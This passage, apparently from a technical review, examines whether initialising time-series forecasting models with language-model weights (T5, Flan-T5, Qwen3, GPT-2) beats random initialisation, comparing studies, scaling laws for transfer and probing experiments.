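Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, trained forecasting models in four sizes, from 20 to 710 million weights, using the architecture of Google's text transformer T5. The main models started from random weights. For comparison, the researchers also trained each size starting from T5 weights pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text. The training data came from 28 datasets with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations. For variety, nine in ten training series were weighted averages of one to three real series, and the rest were synthetic.

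In the two larger sizes, training loss fell faster at first with the text-trained weights, but the randomly initialised networks tended to finish with a lower loss. Ansari and colleagues also compared forecasts on datasets the models had trained on and on new ones. At each size, the network initialised with text-trained weights did about as well as three randomly initialised ones, or slightly worse. They concluded that language model weights "offer no improvement over random initialization".

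Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *MOMENT*. Their model, also called MOMENT, splits 512 values into 64 patches of eight, hides 30% of the patches at random and learns to reconstruct the hidden values. It trains on the Time Series Pile, a collection of several public time-series archives. The researchers trained the smallest version, with about 40 million weights, once from random weights and once from the weights of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained further to follow written instructions. The model that started from random weights eventually reached the lower training loss.

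Goswami and colleagues took this as a sign that there is enough public time-series data to train foundation models from scratch. Their comparison covers one model size and only training loss, so it does not show which start produced better forecasts. They also tested a general model trained on everything in the Pile, so text-trained weights could still help a hospital whose kind of data is rare in public archives.

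### Text-trained weights kept their lead in 2025

Riachi and colleagues also used T5, with text-trained weights from the same published family as those in the Chronos comparison. They trained models with 60, 220 and 770 million weights, using three random seeds for each set-up, and measured validation loss. The time series came from LOTSA, a public collection with more than 27 billion observations, according to Qiu and colleagues.

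The networks that started from text-trained weights finished with lower loss than the randomly initialised ones at every size and with every way of feeding in the numbers. The randomly initialised networks stopped improving early, while the text-trained ones were still improving when training ended. Riachi and colleagues call this a "non-vanishing transfer gap" and argue that no amount of extra time-series data would close it. They contrast it with earlier work on transfer by Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in which the gap disappeared as training data grew.

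They tried three ways of turning values into tokens. The simplest makes each value a token. The lag method adds earlier values to each token, such as the reading from a day before. The third, binning, uses the scheme from Chronos. With text-trained weights, binning gave the lowest loss and the smoothest learning. The lag method was the slowest and had the highest loss, even though it gave the model more information.

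With the first two methods, the text-trained network began with a higher loss than the random one, possibly because of its starting encoder. Riachi and colleagues filled the new input table with copies of the average word vector, so at first every token was a multiple of that vector. The text-trained networks overtook the random ones within a million time-series tokens. That is quick for a network with 220 million weights, but a million values is about eight times as many as the ETTh1 dataset contains.

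Larger networks gained more from pretraining on text. With text-trained weights, they had lower loss than smaller networks, especially early in training, but with random weights they did worse. A larger network has more weights to learn, which is a disadvantage when those weights start out random and training is short.

### Instruction tuning makes a worse start

Riachi and colleagues also tested Flan-T5, which beats plain T5 on language tasks but was a worse start for forecasting. For the first six million time-series tokens, the network started from Flan-T5 had a higher validation loss than the random one. That is nearly 900 times the size of the Illness dataset, so in a field with little data the network might never recover from its poor start. It later overtook the random network and moved towards plain T5's loss, but it stayed behind plain T5 throughout and its learning curve was less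 smooth.

The researchers suspect that instruction tuning makes the weights harder to train further on a new kind of data, but they did not test this explanation. Gruver and colleagues had also got worse forecasts from prompting chat models than from prompting base models, but in Riachi's experiments the harm lasted through millions of tokens of new training. Both results favour the base version of a language model over its assistant version for forecasting.

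Goswami and colleagues used Flan-T5 weights in MOMENT, so their comparison may have understated the benefit of pretraining on text. But the choice of weights cannot fully explain why the two results differ, because the Flan-T5 start ended ahead of the random one in Riachi's experiment and behind it in MOMENT.

### The advantage changes with the bins

In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, Roger, Legate and others from the same group repeated the comparison with Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it on GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection and varied how they scaled and binned the values. They either divided each series by its mean absolute value or standardised it, and made the bins either equal in width or narrower near the centre, following a normal curve. They used 512, 1,024 or 4,096 bins and tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each configuration.

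| Bins | Scaling | Bin widths | MASE, text-trained start | MASE, random start | Change with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | by mean | normal curve | 2.554 | 2.853 | −10% |
| 4,096 | by mean | equal | 2.473 | 2.705 | −9% |
| 4,096 | standardised | equal | 2.594 | 2.639 | −2% |
| 1,024 | by mean | normal curve | 2.519 | 2.473 | +2% |
| 1,024 | by mean | equal | 3.147 | 3.440 | −9% |
| 1,024 | standardised | equal | 2.389 | 2.481 | −4% |
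| 512 | by mean | normal curve | 2.813 | 2.606 | +8% |
| 512 | by mean | equal | 4.868 | 5.226 | −7% |
| 512 | standardised | equal | 2.342 | 2.557 | −8% |

Text-trained weights gave lower error than random ones in seven of nine pairs, and their error was about 4% lower on average across all nine. The best text-trained model had an error of 2.342, against 2.473 for the best randomly initialized one. In the second row, which uses the same scheme as Chronos, the text-trained start was 9% better, although Ansari and colleagues had found no gain with that scheme.

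The very high errors in the eighth row come largely from rounding values to bins. The group calculated that even a predictor that always chose the right bin would have a high error with 512 equal bins and mean scaling. Scaling by the mean puts most series in a small part of the available range, so many bins are almost unused.

The group reports that text pretraining helps most when there are few bins. The table supports this only for standardised series with equal bins, where the gain rises from 2% to 4% to 8% as the number of bins falls. Averaged over all three schemes, the gain instead shrinks from about 7% with 4,096 bins to 3% with 1,024 and 2% with 512. Each entry is a single score with no range over repeated runs, and the change from row to row is as large as the average gain. Text-trained weights probably give a small advantage, but the results are too noisy to show how it depends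 on the number of bins.

### Loss, learning rate and model size

Ansari et al. (Chronos) and Goswami et al. (MOMENT) plotted training loss, while Riachi et al. plotted validation loss. Memorisation can make the two hard to compare because it lowers training loss, but neither Chronos nor MOMENT had much chance to memorise. MOMENT made only two passes over its data, and Chronos trained on random windows from millions of mixed series.

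A more serious problem is that loss doesn't reliably predict forecast error. In two of the nine Qwen3 pairs, the run with the lower training loss had the higher MASE. With 1,024 equal bins and mean scaling, for example, the random start had a slightly lower loss (1.697 against 1.700) but a 9% higher forecast error. This weakens MOMENT's comparison but not the one in Chronos, because Ansari and colleagues also tested the forecasts.

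The training settings in Chronos may have put text-trained weights at a disadvantage. A high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, can erase what a pretrained network has learned before it can help with the new task. Ansari and colleagues describe changing one design choice at a time and keeping the other settings from their main models, which started from random weights with an initial learning rate of 0.001. However, MOMENT used a lower initial rate of 0.0001, and random weights still led to lower training loss than text-trained ones.

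Riachi and colleagues compared the two starts directly in the 220-million-weight network with bins, using learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 and varying the batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and warm-up period. Text-trained weights had the lower validation loss under most settings. However, their summary averages over all settings, which penalizes a start that fails badly under a few of them. A forecaster would use the best setting for each start, so the comparison should be between the best runs. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* comes closer to this because each configuration was tuned, and the text-trained start still did better most of the time.

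The effect of model size points to a weakness in the 2025 result. In Chronos, larger randomly initialised networks had lower training loss and made better forecasts. In Riachi's runs, larger ones did worse even though the architecture was the same, so they probably ended well short of what it can do. Ansari and colleagues trained a 46-million-weight Chronos for a million steps, five times the usual length, and its forecasts kept improving. A plateau in a shorter run is therefore weak evidence that random weights can never catch up with text-trained ones.

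### How long the training ran

Some of the same researchers later found that the randomly initialized network did catch up. Roger and colleagues trained Qwen3 from both starts in 2026. After 128 steps, the text-trained network was far ahead, with a CRPS of 49.5 for the next value, against 151.8 for the random start. By step 4,096, both had reached similar errors, whether the researchers trained all the weights or only some of them. They conclude that text pretraining speeds up learning without changing the final error, although they also write in the main text that the text-trained models reached lower error.

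The scale of the runs helps explain this. With 128 windows per step and 576 values per window, 4,096 steps cover about 300 million values. Chronos trained for 200,000 steps on 256 sequences each, up to 29 billion values, or roughly a hundred times as many. The six million tokens during which Flan-T5 trailed random weights equal about 40 steps of Chronos training. A comparison of the two starts after a few million values will therefore show a large effect of pretraining, which may disappear after billions.

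Transfer between languages follows the same pattern, even though the two kinds of data are much more alike. In *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), a study of language models for Icelandic, networks started from English weights needed at most half as much Icelandic text to match the loss of networks trained from scratch on 80 tokens per weight. Starting from English weights lowered the loss by 0.29 to 0.88 at 10 tokens per weight, depending on model size, but by only 0.08 to 0.14 at 80. Because some advantage remained, a lasting gap of the kind Riachi and colleagues describe is possible, but it would be smaller than the early part of a learning curve suggests.

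Training length doesn't fully explain the differences in results. In the tuned Qwen3 runs in *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, models that started from text-trained weights finished ahead of those that started from random weights in most pairs, but in the Chronos runs they finished level or slightly behind.

These experiments also varied how long the networks trained without shrinking the collection they trained on, and short training is a poor substitute for scarce data. The first few million values that a network trains on from LOTSA come from many datasets in several fields, and nearly all are new to it. A network trained on a small hospital's records goes through the same few series repeatedly and can start to overfit long before it has taken as many steps. A text-trained start might or might not protect against that.

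### Has anyone else found the same?

The three papers that favour text-trained weights on speed or accuracy are not independent, because Alexis Roger and Irina Rish co-wrote all three. Kashif Rasul and Yuriy Nevmyvaka also co-wrote both 2025 papers. Chronos, from Amazon, and MOMENT, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania, share no authors with these papers, and neither group found a lasting benefit from text-trained weights.

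The 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, who work in China and Germany, comes closest to an independent replication. Models that started from text-trained weights beat fully trained models that started from random ones on most datasets, which supports the Mila group's view that the advantage can last to the end of training. However, two datasets accounted for most of the gain on unfamiliar series.

The study's written prompts also favour the text-trained GPT-2, which has already learned the language, while the random one has to learn what the words mean from time-series training alone. The random network is especially disadvantaged on a held-out dataset, because the description is new. Riachi's and Ansari's networks received only numbers, so their comparisons better isolate what the weights contribute to forecasting.

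On single benchmark datasets, the independent evidence tends to favor random weights over text-trained ones. Zheng and colleagues found that Time-LLM forecast better with random weights than with LLaMA's on every dataset they tried, although most of the backbone stayed frozen in both cases.

Even pretraining on time series may give only a small gain over random weights. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven pretrained time-series models with randomly initialized copies of the same architectures. The networks were frozen, and a separate classifier was trained on their outputs to classify series. Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.58 percentage points over 183 comparisons, and the gain was statistically significant for only one of the seven models. Classification is a different task from forecasting, and training the networks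 further might have widened the gap. Still, these models were pretrained on the right kind of data, so their small gain sets a modest standard for text to meet.

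## How much time-series data is text pretraining worth?

The head start from text-trained weights can be expressed as an amount of time-series data. Roger and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks needed 2.3 to 6.8 times as many training steps as text-trained ones to reach the same error. *From Text to Time?* (Zhang, Feng and Li, 2025) found that a frozen GPT-2 backbone forecast about as well as one trained on 15 to 50 million time-series samples. Both groups trained on large collections, so neither figure shows how much text pretraining would help someone with a few hundred observations.

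### Reading the saving off two loss curves

Effective data transfer compares two networks at the same error. Suppose a text-pretrained network reaches some error after training on two years of a hospital's records, and an identical network with random starting weights needs five years of records to get there. Text pretraining was then worth three years of records. For a target loss ℓ, Riachi and colleagues and Roger and colleagues both write

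D_T(ℓ) = L_R⁻¹(ℓ) − L_P⁻¹(ℓ),

where L_R⁻¹(ℓ) is the amount of data the randomly initialised network needs to reach ℓ, and L_P⁻¹(ℓ) is the amount the pretrained one needs. Dividing the two amounts instead of subtracting them gives a multiplier, 2.5 for the hospital. A multiplier of 2.5 could also mean five weeks of records against two, so it needs the underlying amounts beside it.

Both numbers depend on the target accuracy. A pretrained network and a randomly initialized one may need very different amounts of data to reach a mediocre forecast but the same amount to reach a good one. If the randomly initialized network never reaches the target, no finite amount of data makes up the difference, which is how Riachi and colleagues describe the lasting gap they found.

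Estimates also become unstable late in training, because once both loss curves are nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in data. In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, for example, the best text-trained model with 1,024 bins had a MASE of 2.389, and its randomly initialised counterpart had 2.481. The gap is under 4%, but closing it might take a little more data or an enormous amount, or no amount might be enough.

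### The scaling law from text to code

The measure comes from work on transfer from text to code. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers to write Python, some from random weights and others after pretraining on 24 billion characters of text. They varied the size of the networks and the amount of Python, and trained each network until its results stopped improving.

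In one example, a network with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python. To match it, a randomly initialised network of the same size would have needed about 1,000 times as much additional Python, or some 300 million characters. Across many such runs the transferred data followed a simple law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of weights, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The total effective data is D_F + D_T, so the multiplier is (D_F + D_T) / D_F. For the network with 40 million weights, the law gives:

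| Python characters available | Characters transferred from text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 |

The law's 475 is about half the figure in the researchers' own example, so it is only a rough guide to any single case.

The table also shows why the advantage should fade as the target data grows. Because α is well below 1, each tenfold increase in Python data raises the transferred data by only half, so the multiplier falls about sixfold. Text pretraining helps most when data from the target domain is scarcest, which is the intuition behind the weak claim about forecasting.

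Larger networks gain more from pretraining. Since β is about twice α, making the network ten times as large increases the amount of transferred data roughly as much as using a hundred times as much Python data. With little Python data, randomly initialised networks stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept getting better.

The law holds only when data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as having up to a tenth of the data a network would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss. When trained on plenty of Python, their smallest pretrained networks did worse than randomly initialised ones. The researchers call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which they adapt badly. They did not check whether better training settings would fix it. Something similar could explain why randomly initialised networks ended up doing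 better in the Chronos and MOMENT experiments, though not all of those networks were small.

Some of the apparent transfer from English to Python might have come from Python already in the text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-trained networks did about as well on Python as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues then added that much Python to the text. If the Python already there had been responsible, the equivalent amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer from English. Web text also contains tables of measurements, so the same question arises of whether apparent transfer to forecasting comes from time-series data in the text.

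These constants may not apply to time series, because Python contains English in its comments and function names and a column of temperatures does not. The estimated transfer before any fine-tuning rose about tenfold when half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, which are more closely related to Python. Even so, Hernandez and colleagues judged training on Python itself to be much better than training on other languages.

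*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) considers the limit in which pretraining data grow without end while fine-tuning data stay limited. It uses a fitted scaling law to define a "transfer gap" at that limit. A hospital could use such a law to decide whether to gather more records or look for a model with more pretraining. Fitting the law takes many runs with different amounts of both kinds of data.

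### Steps saved on Qwen3

Roger and colleagues applied the idea to forecasting with Qwen3-0.6B, using windows of 512 past values and 64 future ones. They fine-tuned the text-pretrained network in four ways: updating all its weights, adding LoRA to the attention layers, adding LoRA and also training the input and output layers, or training only the input and output layers. The baseline for all four was a randomly initialised network with all its weights trained. They counted the training steps each network needed to reach a given CRPS for the next value.

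| What trains in the text-pretrained network | Steps the random network needs, as a multiple | CRPS after 128 steps, next value: text / random start | CRPS after 128 steps, 64 values: text / random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.8 | 49.5 / 151.8 | 119.0 / 168.9 |
| LoRA on attention | 5.2 | 20.1 / 154.5 | 137.2 / 171.4 |
| LoRA on attention, input and output layers | 3.4 | 22.5 / 50.7 | 138.8 / 137.9 |
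| Input and output layers only | 2.3 | 59.6 / 111.6 | 141.5 / 141.3 |

In the last two columns, the random start has the same parts trained as the text-pretrained network beside it.

Roger and colleagues label their reported multipliers D_T, although they define D_T as a difference, as in the formula above. As a hypothetical example, if the text-pretrained network reached the target after 1,000 steps and the random one after 6,800, the multiplier would be 6.8 and the difference 5,800 steps. With 128 windows per step, the text-pretrained network would need 742,400 fewer windows.

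Some of those windows would be repeats. An epoch, normally one pass through the training data, lasted 5,000 steps in these experiments, so the random network would spend its last 1,800 steps on windows it had already seen. That leaves a saving of 512,000 distinct windows, or about 295 million values.

The real saving was probably smaller, because the two networks had similar errors by step 4,096. With a multiplier of 6.8, the text-pretrained network must have reached the target within about 600 steps for the other to reach it by step 4,096. The saving is then at most about 3,500 steps, or 450,000 windows, which still contain around 2,000 times as many values as ETTh1.

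The results after 128 steps show how much the saving depends on the target CRPS. LoRA on attention alone had less than half the error of training all the weights to predict the next value, yet its multiplier is lower. If the target had been a CRPS of about 20, LoRA would probably have had the larger saving. ARIMA scored 11.9 on the same test, so savings measured this early only show how much less data is needed to reach a poor forecast.

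Text pretraining helped less with longer forecasts. When forecasting 64 values, starting from text-trained weights instead of random ones lowered the CRPS after 128 steps if all weights or only the attention LoRA were trained. In the other two settings, both starting points gave about the same CRPS. The multipliers apply only to forecasts of the next value, so they are of little use to anyone who needs a forecast for the coming week.

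Each multiplier also comes from one network, one collection and one random seed. The three smaller ones don't isolate the contribution of text, because the random baseline could change all its weights and the text-pretrained network could not. They do show that a lightly adapted text model still learned faster than a fully trainable network starting from random weights.

### A frozen GPT-2 against 100 million samples

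Zhang and colleagues measured how much time-series training a backbone needs to match one trained on text. They first examined a problem with earlier tests on small benchmarks. They froze three versions of GPT-2's 12 layers, one trained on text, one on time series and one untrained, and trained a new encoder and decoder for each on every benchmark dataset. The three forecast about equally well, so on small datasets the encoder and decoder can learn enough to hide differences between backbones. Tan and colleagues might therefore have found little use for the language model even if it had something to contribute.

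An encoder and decoder trained on one small dataset also apply the patterns they learned there to other datasets. With GPT-2 frozen between them, a pair trained on exchange rates had an MSE of 1.079 on ETTh1, while a pair trained on Electricity had an MSE of 0.368. The result depended mainly on how closely the training data resembled the test data.

To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 100 million samples from UTSD, a public collection that covers energy, health, transport and other fields. They tested on seven benchmark datasets, which they kept out of the training data. Each model received 672 past values in patches of 96 and forecast the next 96. Four models shared one architecture:

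- The text-trained model kept GPT-2's layers frozen and trained only the encoder and decoder.
- The retrained backbone reused that encoder and decoder, now frozen, around layers that started from random weights and trained on the time series.
- The fully retrained model started every part from random weights and trained all of them.
- The control had frozen layers that passed their input through almost unchanged, with a trained encoder and decoder.

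The table shows MSEs for two of the datasets, first with no target data and then with 10% of it. For the 10% tests, the researchers fine-tuned either the backbone or the encoder and decoder, and the table shows the better result. They did not report results for the control with 10% of the target data.

| Model | Electricity, zero-shot | Electricity, 10% | ETTh2, zero-shot | ETTh2, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
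| Text-trained GPT-2 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.273 | 0.264 |
| Retrained backbone | 0.232 | 0.168 | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| Fully retrained | 0.198 | 0.154 | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Control | 0.921 | – | 0.381 | – |

The fully retrained model beat the text-trained one on all seven datasets in the zero-shot test. The average MSEs were 0.306 for the fully retrained model, 0.328 for the retrained backbone, 0.362 for text-trained GPT-2 and 0.748 for the control. GPT-2's layers clearly helped compared with the control, but training on time series helped more.

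With 10% of the target data, the text-trained model narrowed the gap with the fully retrained model. Its average error fell by 17%, to 0.301, while the fully retrained model's fell by 9%, to 0.278. Zhang and colleagues describe the text-trained model's improvement as limited, which fits its final error, still higher than the fully retrained model's on every dataset, but not the size of the reduction.

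The control makes GPT-2 look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues also trained a tiny model on the same collection, with one linear layer between a narrow encoder and decoder. Its MSE on Electricity was 0.253, against 0.263 for text-trained GPT-2 and 0.921 for the control. The tiny model also beat GPT-2 on ETTh2 and ETTm2, but lost to it on Traffic and exchange rates. ETTh2 and ETTm2 are the two datasets on which text-trained GPT-2 beat the retrained backbone, which the researchers attribute to noise and shifting behaviour that favour models relying on recent values. GPT-2 may therefore have won there because of what it could not fit, rather than what it had learned from text.

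Two further tests showed no clear benefit from text. Rewriting the patches as mixtures of word vectors, as Time-LLM does, raised the zero-shot error on all seven datasets, from 0.476 to 0.782 on ETTh1. When the backbone could train on all 100 million samples, starting it from GPT-2's weights instead of random ones made the errors slightly higher on five datasets and slightly lower on two, changing them by 3% at most. The scaling law for code suggests that the benefit of text pretraining would fade like this with enough data.

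### What the break-even point leaves out

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the backbone on increasing amounts of time-series data and noted when its zero-shot error matched that of text-trained GPT-2. This took between 15 and 50 million samples, depending on the dataset. The researchers call this a relatively small amount and conclude that GPT-2 is not very effective for forecasting. But a firm with one short series could not collect that much data, so for that firm the same result can suggest that text pretraining is valuable.

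However, text did not replace those samples, because the encoder and decoder around GPT-2 were trained on the full collection. The break-even point measures the value of GPT-2's text-trained layers to someone who already has an encoder and decoder fitted to them. It does not count the time-series data used to fit those parts.

In a test on ETTh1, an encoder and decoder trained on the collection's 2-gigabyte version had an MSE of 0.476. Training them on a tenth of the 1-gigabyte version, about a twentieth as much data, raised it only to 0.491. If that holds for other datasets, a few million samples would have been nearly enough, and GPT-2's layers would have saved a meaningful amount of time-series data. But anyone with the full collection can train every part of the model on it, and the model trained that way did better on all seven datasets.

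The comparison also puts the retrained backbone at a disadvantage, because it had to work with an encoder and decoder made for GPT-2. Given the same data, the fully retrained model did better on most datasets. It might have overtaken text-trained GPT-2 with fewer samples, but Zhang and colleagues did not plot its curve.

The number of samples is a poor measure of the amount of data, because the same time points can appear in many samples. The whole UTSD collection has up to one billion time points, according to its description on Hugging Face, and the version used here is a subset. If a sample contains 768 values, as in the tests, 100 million samples contain 77 billion, so each time point must appear in at least 77 samples on average. The whole collection would yield about 1.3 million samples that don't overlap.

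The break-even range can't be converted into a number of measurements without knowing how the researchers picked the smaller sets. If they drew fifteen million windows at random, those windows would cover nearly every measurement in the collection, so the retrained backbone would have needed less training but hardly any less data. If they removed whole series instead, it would have needed less data as well.

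A later version of the study, *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), reaches the milder conclusion that the language model shows some promise but "does not consistently surpass" models trained on large time-series collections.

### Characters, steps and samples

The three estimates look very different, partly because they use different units.

| Study | Transfer | Estimate | Unit |
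|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | text to Python | about 1,000 times the Python available, in one example | characters in the training set |
| Roger and colleagues | text to time series | 2.3 to 6.8 times as many | training steps of 128 windows |
| Zhang and colleagues | text to time series | 15 to 50 million | overlapping samples |

The amount of training data alone could account for much of the difference between the thousandfold saving for code and the sevenfold saving for forecasting, so the two figures do not show that text is worth 150 times less to a forecaster. The figure for code comes from a network with only 300,000 characters to learn from, and under the same law the multiplier drops to 12 at 30 million characters. A Qwen3 network 600 steps into training has already seen about 44 million values, although a character of code is not equivalent to a measurement.

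Training steps can reasonably stand in for data only while each step brings new windows, as the first 5,000 did in Roger and colleagues' runs. On a clinic's short record, needing fewer steps mostly saves computing time. Hernandez and colleagues separated the saving in data from the saving in computing time by training to the end on datasets of fixed size. On the smallest, with 100,000 tokens, pretrained networks needed two to five times fewer passes through the data than randomly initialised ones, in addition to the saving in data.

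Applying Hernandez and colleagues' method to forecasting would mean training both networks on, say, one, three and ten years of the same hospital's records until each one's error on held-back records stops falling, then comparing the curves. They suggest a smaller version for anyone deciding whether to collect more data, which is to fine-tune the pretrained model on 1% and 10% of the existing data and see how quickly the error falls. Repeating those two runs from random weights would give a first estimate of what text pretraining is worth for that dataset.

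## What carries over from text to time series?

A text-trained network can use its general ability to match and continue sequences in forecasting, and its weights are probably easier to train further. Roger and colleagues claim more specifically that learning from text arranges a network's internal states in a way that already suits time series. Their experiments are consistent with that claim, but they used only one small model, and most of the results are also consistent with simpler explanations.

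### Four explanations and what they predict

A network trained on text may learn general mechanisms for copying and continuing patterns. If so, it should be able to continue sequences of meaningless symbols, its pretraining should help most with series that repeat, and disabling the parts that copy should make its forecasts worse.

A network represents each token as a vector at every layer, and pretraining on text may also arrange these vectors so that some directions already follow trends, cycles and jumps. If so, a very simple readout of the frozen network should recover these patterns, and fine-tuning should need to change little.

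The pretrained weights may also just be easier to train, for instance because they have a suitable scale. The network would then learn faster but not necessarily end up more accurate. If scale is the reason, a network that starts from random weights of the same scale should learn about as fast.

Finally, perhaps only the architecture carries over. In that case, a model trained from random weights would forecast as well as one pretrained on text, and even a frozen random network would produce hidden states useful for forecasting.

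A randomly initialised Qwen3 needed several times as many training steps as a text-trained one to reach similar errors. This could be because text pretraining makes the model easier to train, or because it provides copying mechanisms that a random network eventually develops during training. Both explanations could be true, and the loss curves alone can't distinguish between them.

### A frozen GPT-2 on bits, images and proteins

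The idea that text-trained layers can process other kinds of data is older than the work on forecasting. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze most of GPT-2, as Zhou and colleagues later did for GPT4TS, and trained less than 0.1% of the weights.

Lu and colleagues tested the network on seven classification tasks. They compared it with two other frozen networks, one with ordinary random weights and one with random weights that matched the mean and standard deviation of GPT-2's trained weights in each layer. The last column shows how many times faster the text-trained network converged than the one with ordinary random weights.

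| Task | Text-trained | Random | Random, rescaled to match | Speed-up from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a partly hidden string of bits | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 4× |
| Combine two bit strings (XOR) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40× |
| Evaluate nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% | 3× |
| Recognise handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 4× |
| Classify small photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% | 1× |
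| Classify them in grey, pixel by pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% | 2× |
| Predict a protein's fold | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 1× |

Text-trained weights were at least as accurate as random ones on every task, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the results. But rescaling the random weights closed the whole gap on bit recall, nearly nine tenths of it on digits, about three quarters on list operations and half on proteins. It lowered accuracy on both photograph tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that a better choice of scale cannot replace pretraining, though their table also shows that scale accounts for much of the benefit on several tasks.

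On the list task, which requires combining information from many tokens, the text-trained network scored 36% with only two layers, while the random one scored 16%. Scale probably doesn't explain this gap. The text-trained layers passed information between tokens more efficiently, but with six layers, the number GPT4TS uses, the random network nearly caught up, scoring 35% to the text-trained network's 38%.

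A network pretrained on meaningless bit strings scored 97.8% on digits, almost as high as one pretrained on text, but only 7.8% on proteins, lower than one with random weights. The benefits of pretraining therefore depended on the task as well as on what the network had learned, though none of the tasks was forecasting.

### Continuing patterns without meaning

Prompting tests the copying explanation more directly, because the network's weights don't change. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave language models puzzles from ARC, where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. With the grids written as digits, a version of GPT-3 solved 85 of 800 puzzles. They then replaced each digit with a token picked at random from the vocabulary,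 so that a grid might consist of word fragments and punctuation, and the model still solved about 44.

Some of that drop could have occurred because memorised answers no longer helped, since the training text may have included ARC puzzles. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore generated new problems with rules such as reversing, shifting or repeating tokens. Accuracy fell from 75% with ordinary symbols to 58% with random ones, so most of the ability remained without familiar symbols.

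The random symbols resemble the binned series that Riachi and colleagues and Roger and colleagues feed to the network as strings of unrelated word pieces. A general pattern matcher could detect repeated runs of bins from the start, but it would still have to learn which bins are close in value.

Mirchandani and colleagues also asked models to continue sine waves written as whole numbers from 0 to 100. Several did so almost perfectly, and larger models and longer histories gave better results. In this test the symbols were ordinary numbers, whose order the models had learned from text, and the waves had no noise.

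Researchers have a good idea of how transformers copy. *Induction heads*, popularized by *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "7" followed "3" before, the head makes "7" more likely after the next "3". *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters. When *Beyond Semantics* (2025) switched off the strongest 50 or 100 in models from four families, the models became clearly worse at recalling which token had come next.

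Copying can be a forecasting method by itself. *Context parroting* (2025) finds the earlier stretch of the input window most similar to the last few values and uses the values that followed it as the forecast. After 3, 7, 5, 9, 3, 7, it would forecast 5 and 9. The method was based on the observation that Chronos often predicts chaotic systems by copying from its input. Chronos was trained on time series from random weights, so a network can also learn to copy without text.

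Copying has limits on time series because real measurements rarely repeat exactly and a match can be ambiguous. For example, if a spare part's weekly sales repeat the pattern 0, 0, 0, 5, the value after two zeros could be 0 or 5, and only a longer match shows which. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) describes the same problem in text, where a prefix that occurs many times does not identify where to continue. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that even leading models copy less accurately as the input gets longer or more repetitive.

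### Time-series curves from Wikipedia text

To test the geometric explanation, Roger and colleagues looked for time series inside a network that had seen only text. They passed 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through a frozen Qwen3-0.6B. For each token they joined the vectors from all 28 layers into one list of 28,672 numbers, and a linear map turned that list into a single value:

ŷ_t = w · h_t + b,

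where h_t is the list for token t, and w and b are trained. A passage of 512 tokens thus becomes a curve of 512 points.

Training compared each curve with 128 windows drawn from a bank of 10,000 real series and moved it towards the closest one, since no passage had a correct curve to match. A penalty discouraged the curves from all having the same rhythm. After training, the curves' nearest matches in the bank included 686 different series.

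The curves and the real windows were both standardised, so the MSE between them equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. Unrelated curves have an MSE of about 2. The average MSE between a curve and its nearest real series was 0.67, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. On 1,000 new passages, the average MSE was 0.72. The resemblance is moderate, and each match is the best of 10,000 comparisons.

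The researchers repeated the experiment with random weights, with random tokens in place of the passages, and with both. A set-up that produces few kinds of curve might match those few well, so they compared the best matches at equal numbers of distinct series.

| Weights | Input | MSE, best 4 | MSE, best 54 | MSE, best 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-trained | Wikipedia text | 0.254 | 0.350 | 0.441 |
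| Text-trained | random tokens | 0.330 | – | – |
| Random | Wikipedia text | 0.383 | 0.721 | 0.971 |
| Random | random tokens | 0.412 | 0.755 | 1.004 |

Text-trained weights with real text gave the best matches throughout. With random tokens, the trained network's curves matched only four series. For random weights with real text, the paper reports 54 distinct matches, which can't be right if it also gives a score for that set-up's best 200 matches. An error in that count would not change the gap in match quality.

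A map with 28,672 adjustable weights can produce many plausible curves, and finding a match is easier when any of 10,000 targets counts. The map did not simply memorise its passages, since it worked almost as well on new ones. Random networks with a map of the same size did worse, but that comparison does not show which property of the trained states matters. A Wikipedia passage stays on one subject for a while, so some of a trained network's states probably change slowly from word to word, and slow changes look like trends and level shifts. Matching the curves to artificial smooth series, such as random walks, would show whether the map captures anything more specific.

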